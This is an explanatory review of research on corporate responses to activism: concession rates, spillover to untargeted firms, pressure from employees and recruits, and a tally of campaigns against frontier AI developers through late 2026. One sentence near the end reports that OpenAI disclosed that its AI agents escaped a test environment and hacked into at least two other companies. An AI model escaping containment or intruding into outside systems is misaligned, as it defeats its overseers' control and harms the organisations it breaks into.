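*Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism* (Gupta and Briscoe, 2020) studied 558 protests against Fortune 500 companies from 2001 to 2015 and measured each company's politics by its employees' campaign donations. Companies with more liberal staff conceded more often, even after the researchers adjusted for the political slant of the protesters' demands. Gupta and Briscoe argue that liberal decision-makers are quicker to accept that the company's activities are connected to the activists' complaint.

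Employees' politics mattered more when they worked closer to headquarters. In *Companies' political leanings influence engagement with activists* (2019), Briscoe explains that an executive may be more inclined to follow employees' views if he or she has to "walk down the hall and face them". The effect was also stronger when a company's politics differed from those of its industry or local community.

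Gupta recommends that activists look for companies that are easy to shame, and for companies whose staff share the activists' outlook, which they can use to build momentum. This advice makes sense if liberal companies are more open to persuasion, but they might instead concede because refusing would have worse consequences for them. In Briscoe's example, an executive who refuses has to face disapproving colleagues. Liberal employees might also complain publicly or resign, and the company's customers might share their views. Donations also reveal the politics only of employees who donate, who may be unusually senior or politically active.

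It's uncertain whether leaders or staff matter more. Kellogg Insight describes a study by McKean and King of companies that signed public letters supporting progressive causes. Agreement between top managers and employees predicted signing, but neither the chief executive's politics nor the employees' politics did so alone. Signing a letter differs from yielding to a protest, because a company may be able to stay silent without much harm to itself.

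### Absorbing or taming critics

Committees and reports might also help companies neutralise activism. In 1949 the sociologist Philip Selznick described co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to reduce the threat they pose. McDonnell and colleagues think activists can also gradually gain influence over the company this way. But they acknowledge that activists who work closely with a committee may moderate their demands, a possibility their study did not test.

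If activists do moderate their demands, the receptivity score would be misleading. A company that used to fight proposals for large pollution cuts might settle a series of requests for more data, and its score would rise although its position had not changed. Hiring former activists is similarly ambiguous, because they may argue for the cause inside the company but they also stop criticising the company from outside. Many of the directors on these committees come from charities and campaign groups, but activists have no direct role in them.

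Partnerships with activist groups seem to reduce attacks from other groups. *Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) examined relations between 136 environmental organisations and 600 US companies. Companies faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits when they worked with a group that was well connected within the movement or known for confrontation. Criticism from the media and others also declined. The researchers tried to account for the possibility that companies that already face less conflict attract more partners. They attribute the effect to partners sharing favourable information about the company and to the signal sent by the partnership.

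The decline in criticism fits the taming account, but other groups may have had good reasons to ease off. *Ripple effects* measured conflict, so it can't tell whether the companies had reduced the harm they caused. Some partnerships do produce changes. The one between McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund, which began in 1990, eliminated 30% of the company's waste, according to Odziemkowska, in *Friend or foe?*

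Colorado State University's *Research identifies tactics for successful activist campaigns* reports that companies that had already engaged with activists and changed their practices seemed more resistant to later campaigns. This finding conflicts with the idea that each campaign makes the next one easier, unless the later campaigns asked for more. Companies tend to make the cheapest changes first, so the remaining demands cost more to grant. A restaurant chain might agree to report on its packaging but refuse to change its menu.

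## Effects on firms that were not targeted

Researchers use the term spillover for a campaign's effects on companies it doesn't target. A group that can run only one or two campaigns at a time depends on spillover to change the rest of an industry. The published concession rates don't count spillover, whether it helps or harms the cause.

A campaign can reach other firms by four routes:

- fear of being next, when managers see activists attack a rival and reform to avoid the same treatment;
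- information, when the campaign reveals what customers or neighbours want;
- imitation, when a firm copies one that conceded because it assumes the other had good reasons;
- shared damage, when the public blames the whole industry and every firm in it suffers.

The same tactic can make untargeted firms more likely to copy a concession in one way and less likely in another. A sit-in may frighten their managers, but it may also convince them that the target gave in only to end the sit-in, which gives them no reason to make the same concession.

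### Fear of being next

Amer and Bonardi draw on research into pollution inspections to explain managers' fear of being targeted next. Plant managers who see regulators inspect and penalise other plants expect more inspections of their own, so they comply more. Amer and Bonardi expect managers to react the same way when activists attack rivals. Activists do sometimes move from one company to the next. The animal rights group Viva! demonstrated against the British retailer Marks & Spencer over duck farming in 2004, then aimed its 2009 Christmas campaign at Sainsbury's.

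Suppose a campaign would cost a retailer $10 million, and after activists target a rival, the retailer's managers raise their estimate of the chance that they will be targeted too from 5% to 20%. A reform that was certain to prevent a campaign would then be worth $2 million to them, up from $500,000.

Several earlier studies cited by Amer and Bonardi found that firms improved their practices after activists targeted others in the industry with shareholder proposals, boycotts or online campaigns. In Amer and Bonardi's own British sample, only companies with middling environmental records improved. A small group's budget also limits how much it can worry firms it hasn't targeted. The Rainforest Action Network could afford about two campaigns at a time, so other companies had some reason to feel safe while those were running.

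### Concessions that persuade others

In 2009, US students campaigning against the clothing manufacturer Russell Athletic counted on this fear, but it helped them little. Russell had closed a factory in Honduras after efforts to unionise its 1,300 workers. United Students Against Sweatshops pressed universities, Russell's biggest organisational customers, to cut ties unless the company reopened the factory. Within a year, more than 75 major universities had pledged to cut ties on those terms, many of them without being targeted, and Russell gave in.

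*For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (2016) summarises a study by Briscoe, Gupta and Anner of how the campaign spread. They interviewed activists and administrators, and compared how untargeted universities responded to concessions won by disruption with how they responded to concessions won by evidence. The students began with protests and sit-ins, which persuaded a few of the targeted universities but did not cause others to follow. Organisers then took workers from the closed factory to a limited number of campuses to describe how the company had treated them. These visits led both targeted and untargeted universities to join.

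Administrators elsewhere had discounted the early wins because they thought a university shouldn't give in to intimidation. A calculation shows why discounting them is reasonable. Suppose an administrator thinks there is a 50% chance that the complaint against Russell is sound. If another university would drop Russell 80% of the time when the complaint is sound and 20% of the time when it isn't, that decision should raise the administrator's estimate to 80%. If a sit-in raises those two rates to 95% and 85%, the same decision should raise the estimate to only about 53%.

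The order of events weakens the comparison, because the protests had already publicised the dispute and won over a few universities by the time the workers toured. The tour might have achieved less if it had come first. Briscoe and colleagues think that early disruption can make later persuasion easier. Administrators also have a reason to deny that protests frighten them. A university can probably switch to another clothing supplier fairly cheaply, but persuasion alone may not be enough to get a manufacturer to reopen a factory.

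By the same calculation, a concession by a stubborn company can be especially persuasive. Suppose a firm known for resisting activists would adopt a disputed practice 30% of the time when the practice is good for business, and 2% of the time when it isn't. If another manager thought there was a 50% chance that the practice was good for business, seeing this firm adopt it should raise that estimate to about 94%.

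Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford studied how health benefits for employees' same-sex partners spread through the Fortune 500 between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to adopt the benefits after firms known for resisting activists had done so than after firms known for yielding had. In 2008, Briscoe and Safford named this the "Nixon-in-China effect", because President Nixon was so well known as an anti-communist that his visit to Beijing could not be attributed to sympathy for communism.

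Domestic partner benefits spread quickly. According to *Working It Out* (2004), no major US corporation offered them in 1990, but over 200 of the Fortune 500 did by early 2004. i4cp's *Off the Fringe* (2000) put the share at nearly a fifth in 2000. The three big US carmakers adopted the benefits together that year, and Kim Mills of the Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights group, called their decision "a signal to other companies that there is a good business reason" to do the same. Benefits experts quoted in *Conservative IBM ups the ante in domestic partners benefits* had expected each well-known adopter to make the benefits seem more standard.

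However, resistant companies tend to adopt a practice late, when it is already becoming normal, so other companies might follow for the same reasons the resistant company adopted it. *Working It Out* reports that most adopters had also faced pressure from their own lesbian, gay and bisexual employees. A company that no outside group had targeted could therefore still have been responding to a campaign. Its employees may have noticed that a resistant competitor had adopted the practice and used this as an argument.

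Briscoe and Safford (2018) return to the case in *Movement-Led Institutional Change* to examine how uncertainty about a contested practice changes as it spreads. A surprising adopter presumably matters most while managers are still unsure how customers will react, because once 200 large companies have tried something without disaster, managers learn little from one more.

### What Target learned from protests against Walmart

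Between 1998 and 2008, Walmart proposed 2,049 new US stores, faced protests against 805 of them (39%) and opened 1,234. Its closest rival, Target, proposed 1,110, faced protests against 74 (7%) and opened 1,046. News reports attributed the difference to Target's better image. Yue, Rao and Ingram (2013), in *Information Spillovers from Protests against Corporations*, argue that Target also learned from watching Walmart. In 77% of the places where Target proposed a store, Walmart had proposed one within 15 miles in the previous three years.

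Walmart's strategy made this easier. *Trouble in Store* (Ingram, Yue and Rao, 2010) found that Walmart used store proposals as cheap tests of local opinion and withdrew them if they met protests, especially protests that suggested further trouble. Target could watch the results without running its own tests.

Yue and colleagues collected records of protests from news databases and activists' websites, then examined whether Target proposed a store in a given town in a given year. Their full sample covers 62,576 combinations of town and year. An unmeasured feature of a town could attract both Walmart and Target, or provoke protesters as well. They therefore estimated four equations together, for Walmart's proposals, the protests, Walmart's withdrawals and Target's proposals, and allowed the unmeasured influences to be correlated.

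Target was actually somewhat more likely to propose a store where a larger share of Walmart's proposals had met protest. But its response depended on who was protesting and why:

| Kind of protest against Walmart | Effect on Target's proposals |
|---|---|
| Led by residents, merchants or local politicians | Fewer |
| Backed by a union | No clear effect |
| Complaints only about Walmart, such as its choice of site | More |
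| Complaints about big stores in general | No reliable effect |
| Attempts to cap the size of new stores | Fewer |

Yue and colleagues argue that Target discounted union-backed protests against Walmart because national organisations oppose Walmart almost everywhere, so Target could learn little about a particular town from their protests. Local opposition was more informative, particularly where Target had no store and had made no recent proposal. Target's average chance of proposing a store in an area in a given year was about 1%. The estimates imply that one more locally led protest would reduce a 1% chance to 0.5% where Target had a store or a recent proposal, and to 0.1% elsewhere.

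These figures assume that the share of Walmart's proposals meeting protest stays the same. If Walmart has made only one proposal nearby, a protest raises that share from zero to 100%, and a higher share made Target more likely to come. The combined estimates imply that a locally led protest against big stores in general would change Target's chance of coming from 1% to roughly 0.4% in an unfamiliar area and 1.3% in a familiar one. If the complaints were only about Walmart, the chance would rise to about 1.8% in both kinds of area. The margins of error are wide, but protest alone clearly didn't keep Target away.

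In unfamiliar areas, Target also avoided places where Walmart often withdrew. This result held when the researchers changed the distance and number of years they counted, but the published averages imply that it is based on only about 40 Target proposals.

Local governments were involved in many of these disputes. The researchers counted demands for public hearings, referendums and zoning restrictions as protests. A cap on store size would also have applied to Target, so Target may have avoided those towns because it expected a law, regardless of what it had learned about local opinion.

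When Target came to a town first and met protests, Walmart was less likely to follow, even if the complaints were only about Target. Walmart may have expected a town that objected to Target to object even more to Walmart, because Walmart had a worse image.

### When spillover works against the campaign

A protest that replaced Walmart with Target was at best a partial success for residents who wanted to keep out all big stores. Activists who make a company withdraw can leave an opening for a competitor that does the same thing. Yue and colleagues advise protesters to aim their complaints accurately. If protesters object to a practice but attack one company's particular faults, its rivals can present themselves as the acceptable alternative.

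A boycott can have the same problem. If customers leave the target for a rival that has the same practice, the rival gains sales and the practice continues. Suppose a boycott costs one company $10 million in sales, and $8 million of that goes to a rival that treats its suppliers no better. The first company has a reason to reform, but the rival has gained sales because it wasn't targeted. It will want to reform only if it thinks activists will target it next.

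*Radical Repertoires* tracked campaigns against 300 large companies between 1993 and 2007 and found that some companies joined activist groups in sponsoring boycotts of other companies, industries or governments. The sponsors were typically firms that activists targeted repeatedly and that were losing ground to the activists. These boycotts can help the activists' cause by putting pressure on firms they lack the resources to target, but they also let the sponsoring company improve its image by drawing attention to someone else's conduct.

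### Shared damage and weak common standards

Some campaigns threaten a whole industry because the public can't easily tell its members apart. In 2019, Greenpeace demonstrated at Nestlé's annual meeting over single-use plastic packaging, which food companies generally relied on. A competitor with better packaging might still lose customers who came to distrust the industry. No company can repair the industry's reputation alone, so companies have a reason to act together.

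The chemical industry is the best-studied example. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's Canadian trade association created a set of safety and environmental principles called Responsible Care, which its US counterpart adopted in 1988. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, but by less after the US programme began.

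But Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that the programme's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no explicit penalties at the time, so a company could join for the reputation and change little. Members may have differed from non-members in other ways, so it is hard to say whether joining slowed them down. Still, the two studies together suggest that a common standard can protect an industry's reputation without making its members improve faster than other companies. Barnett and King studied accidents, and a standard might protect companies less against activists who know its weaknesses.

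A weak standard can also make the next campaign harder. Each company can answer criticism by pointing to its membership. The public may see less need for a law, as with other voluntary programmes.

A strong common standard could help activists more than several separate concessions, because no company would lose business to a rival that refused to change. Such a standard would need demanding rules, independent inspections and penalties for violations, and an industry under pressure has little reason to volunteer for all three.

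### Spillover or a common cause

Companies can change at about the same time without influencing one another. If an industry expects a new law, the activists' target and its rivals may all prepare for it, and the rivals will seem to have followed the target.

The spread of same-sex partner benefits in the oil industry shows how easily a shared response to a law can look like imitation. GayToday describes a 1999 Human Rights Campaign report on a San Francisco law that required companies doing business with the city to treat employees' domestic partners and spouses alike. Chevron, which was based there, adopted the benefits first, and Shell, BP Amoco and Mobil soon followed. The report held the law directly responsible, although the dates alone might suggest that the other three companies had copied Chevron. A year later, the report's main author, Mills, called the carmakers' adoption a signal.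 Both explanations could be right, since about two employers a week were adopting the benefits even without the law.

Public opinion can also cause both targeted and untargeted firms to change. Rice Business' *Corporate activism tends to follow, not lead, social change* reports research on Fortune 500 companies' public communications, which found that the companies typically spoke out on an issue only after opinion had shifted or courts had ruled. Speaking out is easier than changing a practice, but companies might time both the same way.

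To identify spillover, researchers need untargeted firms that face the same legal and public pressures but differ in their exposure to the campaign. Yue and colleagues come fairly close to this in their study of how Target responded to protests against Walmart. How well local protests predicted Target's decisions depended on whether it knew the area, which would be unlikely if Target had simply disliked towns where the protesters had support. The unmeasured features of towns that made Walmart withdraw also tended to attract Target, so they are unlikely to explain why Target stayed away. But the researchers had no source of variation that affected the protests without possibly affecting Target directly, so their correction for unmeasured influences relies on statistical assumptions.

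Activists could provide a much better test of spillover by choosing their first target at random from a list of similar companies. Researchers would record beforehand which other companies shared customers, suppliers or a home city with each candidate. Expected regulation would equally affect companies connected to the chosen target and companies connected to the other candidates, so any later difference between the two groups would be spillover.

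The timing of that difference would help show whether fear or imitation caused it. Firms that fear being targeted next should start to reform when the campaign begins, whereas imitators should wait until the target concedes. If the target refuses and its rivals reform anyway, they can't be imitating its concession.

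## Employees and recruits as a source of pressure

Companies also depend on the people who work for them. Activists who can't reduce a company's sales or worry its investors might still win if engineers turn down its job offers or threaten to leave. For an outside campaign to work this way, three things have to happen:

- the company's image gets worse among its staff and possible recruits;
- as a result, fewer good candidates apply, more employees leave, or those who stay work less hard;
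- managers see this happening, or fear that it will, and concede to protect hiring.

Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. The second has the most evidence, while the third has very little that concerns actual campaigns.

### Reputation and job applicants

*Corporate social performance and organizational attractiveness to prospective employees* (Turban and Greening, 1997) compared independent ratings of companies' social performance with their attractiveness as employers. Companies with better ratings were more attractive, but the correlations for community relations, employee relations and product quality were only 0.16 to 0.25, so each would account for at most about 6% of the variation in attractiveness.

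Companies that treat the public well may also offer better jobs, which could be what attracts applicants. To separate the two, Greening and Turban ran a later experiment in which they varied the company's record themselves. Prospective applicants were more likely to pursue jobs at responsible firms than at firms with poor reputations.

*Good Deeds and Misdeeds* suggests instead that applicants prefer companies they have heard of, whether for good conduct or bad. In that study, familiarity accounted for the whole link between a company's social performance and its attractiveness to applicants. If this is right, a campaign that names an obscure company could even help it recruit, while one that names Google would make little difference because engineers already know it.

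The most direct evidence that campaigns make people leave is about company directors. *Take a Stand or Keep Your Seat* (McDonnell and Cobb, 2019) found that more directors left after boycotts, especially those who shared the activists' politics. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the study covered 120 boycotts between 2000 and 2014 and that director turnover was 30% higher at boycotted firms than at others. The effect appeared only when the share price fell and the criticism was surprising.

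Ordinary employees may react less than directors do, because a director usually has another main job and can leave more easily. Employees may also know more about the company, so an activist's accusation is less likely to surprise them.

### What workers will give up

More than 90% of the business students surveyed in *Corporate Social Responsibility Reputation Effects on MBA Job Choice* (2003) said they would take less money to work for a responsible company, but answering did not require them to give up any pay.

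In *Polarizing Corporations*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2023) asked 1,206 users of a Brazilian job site to rate 20 invented job advertisements each. They told the users that the site would use the ratings to pick real vacancies for them, which gave the users a reason to answer honestly. The researchers randomly varied the pay, benefits and description of the employer. Evidence of responsible practices raised a job's appeal as much as a pay rise of about 8% of the respondents' average wage, and about 60% as much as working from home did.

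Using the same data in a model of the labour market, Colonnelli and colleagues estimated that responsible practices were worth about 16% of pay to skilled workers and 1.4% to unskilled ones. This suggests that companies employing highly educated people have more to lose from a bad image. However, only environmental claims and one certificate, B Corp, had a clear effect. Claims about governance, including whistleblowing policies, did not, although they are closer to what critics of AI companies usually want. Only about 5% of the people invited took part, and the study didn't cover which jobs they later accepted.

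*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments that measured the pay people asked for to do real work. In the first, 434 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very short jobs, stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, while the others asked for 15.8 cents. The 11% difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

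The most highly rated workers responded more strongly to the message. Without it, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed most of this premium. This would matter a lot to companies competing for the best people, but the comparison group included only about 23 workers with perfect ratings.

In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry jobs at a start-up. Those who had read that the company wanted to benefit society and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $131. A few very high bids account for much of that gap. When Burbano left out the highest and lowest 2% of bids and adjusted for some of the freelancers' characteristics, the difference fell to $33. The message also promised excellent service to customers, which may have affected the bids.

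Wage records provide evidence on longer-term jobs. *Polarization, Purpose and Profit* (Ferreira and Nikolowa, 2026) cites a finding by Krueger, Metzger and Wu that workers earn 9% less in more sustainable sectors. This gap is close to the Brazilian estimate, but it may partly reflect a possibility Burbano notes, that less capable workers choose responsible employers. Those workers would probably earn less anywhere.

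*Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) found that a message about charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work.

These experiments tested good news about employers the workers barely knew, but activist campaigns spread bad news, often about famous companies. In Burbano's first experiment, some workers took the employer's charitable giving as a sign that it treated its workers well, and those workers accepted lower pay. An engineer who has worked at a company for five years already knows how it treats its workers.

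An employer's image also matters only in comparison with other employers' images. In Colonnelli and colleagues' model, responsible practices don't affect where people work if every firm adopts them. By the same logic, a campaign that damages all AI companies' reputations equally gives researchers no reason to switch between them, though some might leave the industry.

### Whether managers concede to keep staff

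Some employers see good conduct as a recruitment tool. When Colonnelli and colleagues surveyed 1,067 Brazilian business owners, 27% named attracting and keeping talent as a main benefit of responsible practices. About twice as many named a better reputation in general.

*Corporate social responsibility as a defense against knowledge spillovers* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2019) tested whether companies become more socially responsible when their employees can more easily leave for competitors. Under a US legal doctrine called inevitable disclosure, courts can stop employees who know trade secrets from joining a competitor. Courts in 14 states rejected the doctrine between 1991 and 2013. One to two years later, companies in these states had improved their social responsibility ratings relative to companies elsewhere. The companies did not control the courts' decisions, so the threat of losing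 staff probably caused the improvement.

No activists had to be involved, however, and companies can keep staff in other ways. Flammer and Kacperczyk asked business people what they would do if a change in the law made it easier for rivals to obtain their company's knowledge. About 93% said they would give employees more authority and involvement, and 69% said they would try to make the company more environmentally friendly.

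The company could also raise pay to keep its employees. Suppose it employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and a campaign makes the job worth 10% less to all of them. Keeping them would cost another $100 million a year. If only one in ten cares, and the company can raise pay for those people alone, keeping them would cost $10 million a year. Managers would then refuse any demand that cost more than that, unless the campaign also hurt them in some other way.

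### Protest from inside the company

Employees can also make their own demands. Unlike secondary stakeholders, they have a contract with the firm, so they can refuse assignments, stop work or resign. They may learn about a project before journalists do, and managers can't easily dismiss them as outsiders who don't understand the business. A workforce that shares the activists' politics can also make a company more open to outside protest.

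Employees who put pressure on a company also depend on it for pay, promotion and continued employment. *The Career Consequences of Workplace Protest Participation* examined the American football players who knelt during the national anthem in 2016. Players who protested were more likely to leave their teams, although this depended on how sensitive the team was to the movement. The association doesn't show whether teams pushed them out.

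Companies sometimes retaliate openly against employees who protest. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and more soon afterwards, saying that they had disrupted other people's work. A petition is harder to punish, because it doesn't stop anyone from working and the company would have to dismiss everyone who signed.

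### Google and Project Maven

Google had been more accommodating in 2018, when employees objected to Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel Google's work on it and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". They warned that the project would damage Google's ability to compete for talent, the same argument that outside activists would need managers to believe. About a dozen employees reportedly resigned.

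In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The concession was substantial, though less than the employees had asked for.

The employees probably caused Google's withdrawal, since their protest generated much of the news coverage. It is less clear whether managers feared resignations or bad publicity. Academics outside the company had also called on Google to withdraw. The contract was tiny for Google, so giving it up cost little immediately, although it might have led to larger military contracts.

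Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in 2025. The following year, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says that Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. By then the companies also risked losing government business if they refused the military, which made this demand more expensive to grant than the one in 2018.

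### Resignations over safety

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team working on the control of highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and called for the company to put more of its effort into safety. OpenAI dissolved the team, then set up a board safety committee later that month. The committee may have been a response to the criticism, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new flagship model and had other reasons to reassure the public.

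A dispute over exit agreements produced a clearer concession. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this in May 2024, the company said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise. The terms were embarrassing and OpenAI gave up little by dropping them, so this isn't evidence that resignations can change how a company develops AI.

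The next month, 13 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns without punishment. According to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, they said AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out. Some signers still worked at OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind, although The Verge describes all 13 as former OpenAI employees. Several of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which suggests they feared the consequences.

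### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The most recent of these employee letters, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had little to do with dissent. It was published on 28 July 2026, and one early version lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They made no demand on their employers and threatened no harm, so their request wasn't private politics. Many of them were also the people an employee campaign would normally try to persuade, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

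Managers might sign the letter because, as it explains, each company is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A limit on every company would hurt each of them less than a concession made alone. National chain stores had a similar reason to want a civil rights law that also covered their competitors. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, went further and wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for such a limit voluntarily, before the government got involved.

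OpenAI responded favourably, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September 2026, Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*).

The letter probably did not cause the companies' basic position, though it may have made these statements easier to make. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Amodei, who had signed the letter, wrote that two things had convinced him to call for a slower pace, the first being the speed of recent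 progress.

### Scarce researchers and valuable shares

OpenAI's staff showed how powerful they could be in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days. Investors were pressing for the same result, but the employees had leverage of their own because OpenAI could do little without its researchers.

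That threat was credible partly because the employees' financial interests favoured it. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. A demand to slow development would put many employees' financial interests in conflict with their concerns. If a researcher owns $5 million of shares and a slowdown would reduce the company's value by 10%, winning would cost that researcher $500,000. Resigning could cost much more if some of the shares had not yet vested, because the researcher would forfeit them.

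Frontier AI developers pay their researchers so much because they are hard to replace, which gives the researchers bargaining power. A researcher with enough savings can also afford to resign on principle. But high pay can discourage employees from using that power, and most will probably find it easier to sign a petition than to give up the job.

Objectors who resign can weaken the opposition inside a company. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers object to its safety practices. Half of them resign, and the company replaces them with recruits, 10% of whom object. The number of objectors falls from 200 to 110, so the next petition will probably get fewer signatures. People who dislike the company's reputation may not apply, which would lower the number further. McDonnell told Stanford Social Innovation Review that one of the "most frightening" findings about boycotts was that they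 might drive out the activists' most likely allies on the board.

Departures put more pressure on a company when the people who leave strengthen a rival. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Leike joined it soon after resigning. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep its safety researchers content. But Anthropic's founding also created another company training frontier models, which people worried about the pace of AI development may not want.

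Employees' bargaining power may also be shrinking. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. Managers have less to fear from an engineer's resignation when AI can do more of that engineer's work. Researchers who decide which ideas to pursue may keep their leverage for longer, but there are far fewer of them.

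## What campaigns against frontier AI developers have obtained

Outsiders have less leverage over AI companies than the researchers who build the models, and so far they have won less. Since 2023, they have written open letters to frontier AI developers, marched on their offices, boycotted ChatGPT and gone on hunger strike. The table codes the best-known campaigns roughly the way studies of boycotts do. The coverage column is a judgement, not a count of articles.

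| Target and date | Demand | Tactic | Coverage | Response | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI developers, March 2023 | Pause the largest training runs for six months | Open letter | Worldwide | No pause | – |
| Google DeepMind, June to August 2025 | Prompt safety reports that name outside testers | Protest, then a letter from 60 lawmakers | National | Named one tester, promised nothing new | – |
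| Anthropic, September 2025 | Stop developing more powerful AI | Hunger strike | Technology press | None during the strike | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Promise to stop releasing frontier models if rivals do | Hunger strike | Technology press | None during the strike | – |
| OpenAI, from early 2026 | End executives' donations to Trump and big tech super PACs; refuse mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Boycott and rally | Worldwide | Tighter surveillance clause; president stopped giving to one super PAC | Clause: outsiders can't check. Donations: apparently, so far |
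| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Stop the AI race | March | Local | No halt | – |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Publish promised risk assessments | Public accusation | National | Not published by 14 September | – |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Meet any one of eight conditions | Hunger strike | Local and technology press | None by 2 December | – |

In a walkout on 20 October 2026, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco office and others protested in 50 US cities and college campuses. They wanted a freeze on AI development, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the organisers, a nonprofit called Irreplaceable, were mainly trying to get Congress to regulate AI. The table leaves out the walkout because its main target was the government rather than a company.

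### What eight campaigns can show

Two of the eight campaigns won a partial concession on a lenient reading, and at most one, the boycott, did on a strict reading. Two successes in eight are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 65%, and one in eight with a rate from under 1% to about 53%. Both ranges include the success rate of ordinary boycotts, roughly one in four, so we can't tell from this record whether AI developers are more or less likely than other companies to concede.

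Even those ranges overstate what the evidence can show, because they assume a random sample of independent cases. The set includes only campaigns that reporters noticed or organisers documented, so it has the same gaps as the boycott samples, and several of the campaigns share a target. Three are also too recent to judge. King's study allowed companies six months to concede, which would give Anthropic until late May 2027 to respond to its latest hunger striker.

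Four of the campaigns asked companies to halt or pause development, or to promise to halt if rivals agreed, and none succeeded. We would expect this if the concession cost is very high. But even if each campaign had a one-in-four chance of success, all four would fail about a third of the time.

Individual cases are more useful than the totals, since the order of events can rule out some explanations of why a company changed course.

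### Google DeepMind's late safety report

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' risks and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing them. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model.

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the activist group PauseAI, describes what happened next. On 3 April a Google manager said there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". On 9 April *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the omission. Google published a card on 16 April, and on 28 April added that outside testers had taken part, without naming them.

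PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* calls the 30 June protest at DeepMind's London office the group's biggest yet. PauseAI published the lawmakers' letter on 29 August. Google released the model card before both, so it can't have been a concession to either. Press criticism may have led Google to release the card sooner, although Google may always have planned to publish one when the model left its experimental stage.

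The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, with dates. DeepMind replied that it was already meeting its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Its spokesperson said that outside testers, including the government's UK AI Security Institute, check its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

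In April, Google had not answered Fortune's direct questions about the institute's role. By naming the institute, Google met a small part of what the letter asked for, and this is the only gain PauseAI can plausibly claim. Google gave up almost nothing by doing so, and the statement didn't say whether the institute had tested the model before release, which was the point of the original promise.

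### The ChatGPT boycott and the Pentagon contract

The QuitGPT boycott began over the millions of dollars that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to MAGA Inc, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports President Trump. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, the organisers say they will stop only when their demands are "met and verified". They want OpenAI's executives to end all donations to Trump and to big tech super PACs, and the company to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons.

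The boycott grew quickly after 27 February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work just after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Euronews (2026) reports that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety. On 2 March, OpenAI announced that it and the Pentagon had added language to the contract.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes both the original and the amended surveillance terms. The original clause barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) explains that this wording left out location records, browsing histories and financial details that the government can buy from data brokers. The added text explicitly covers purchased data and bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance".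 The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

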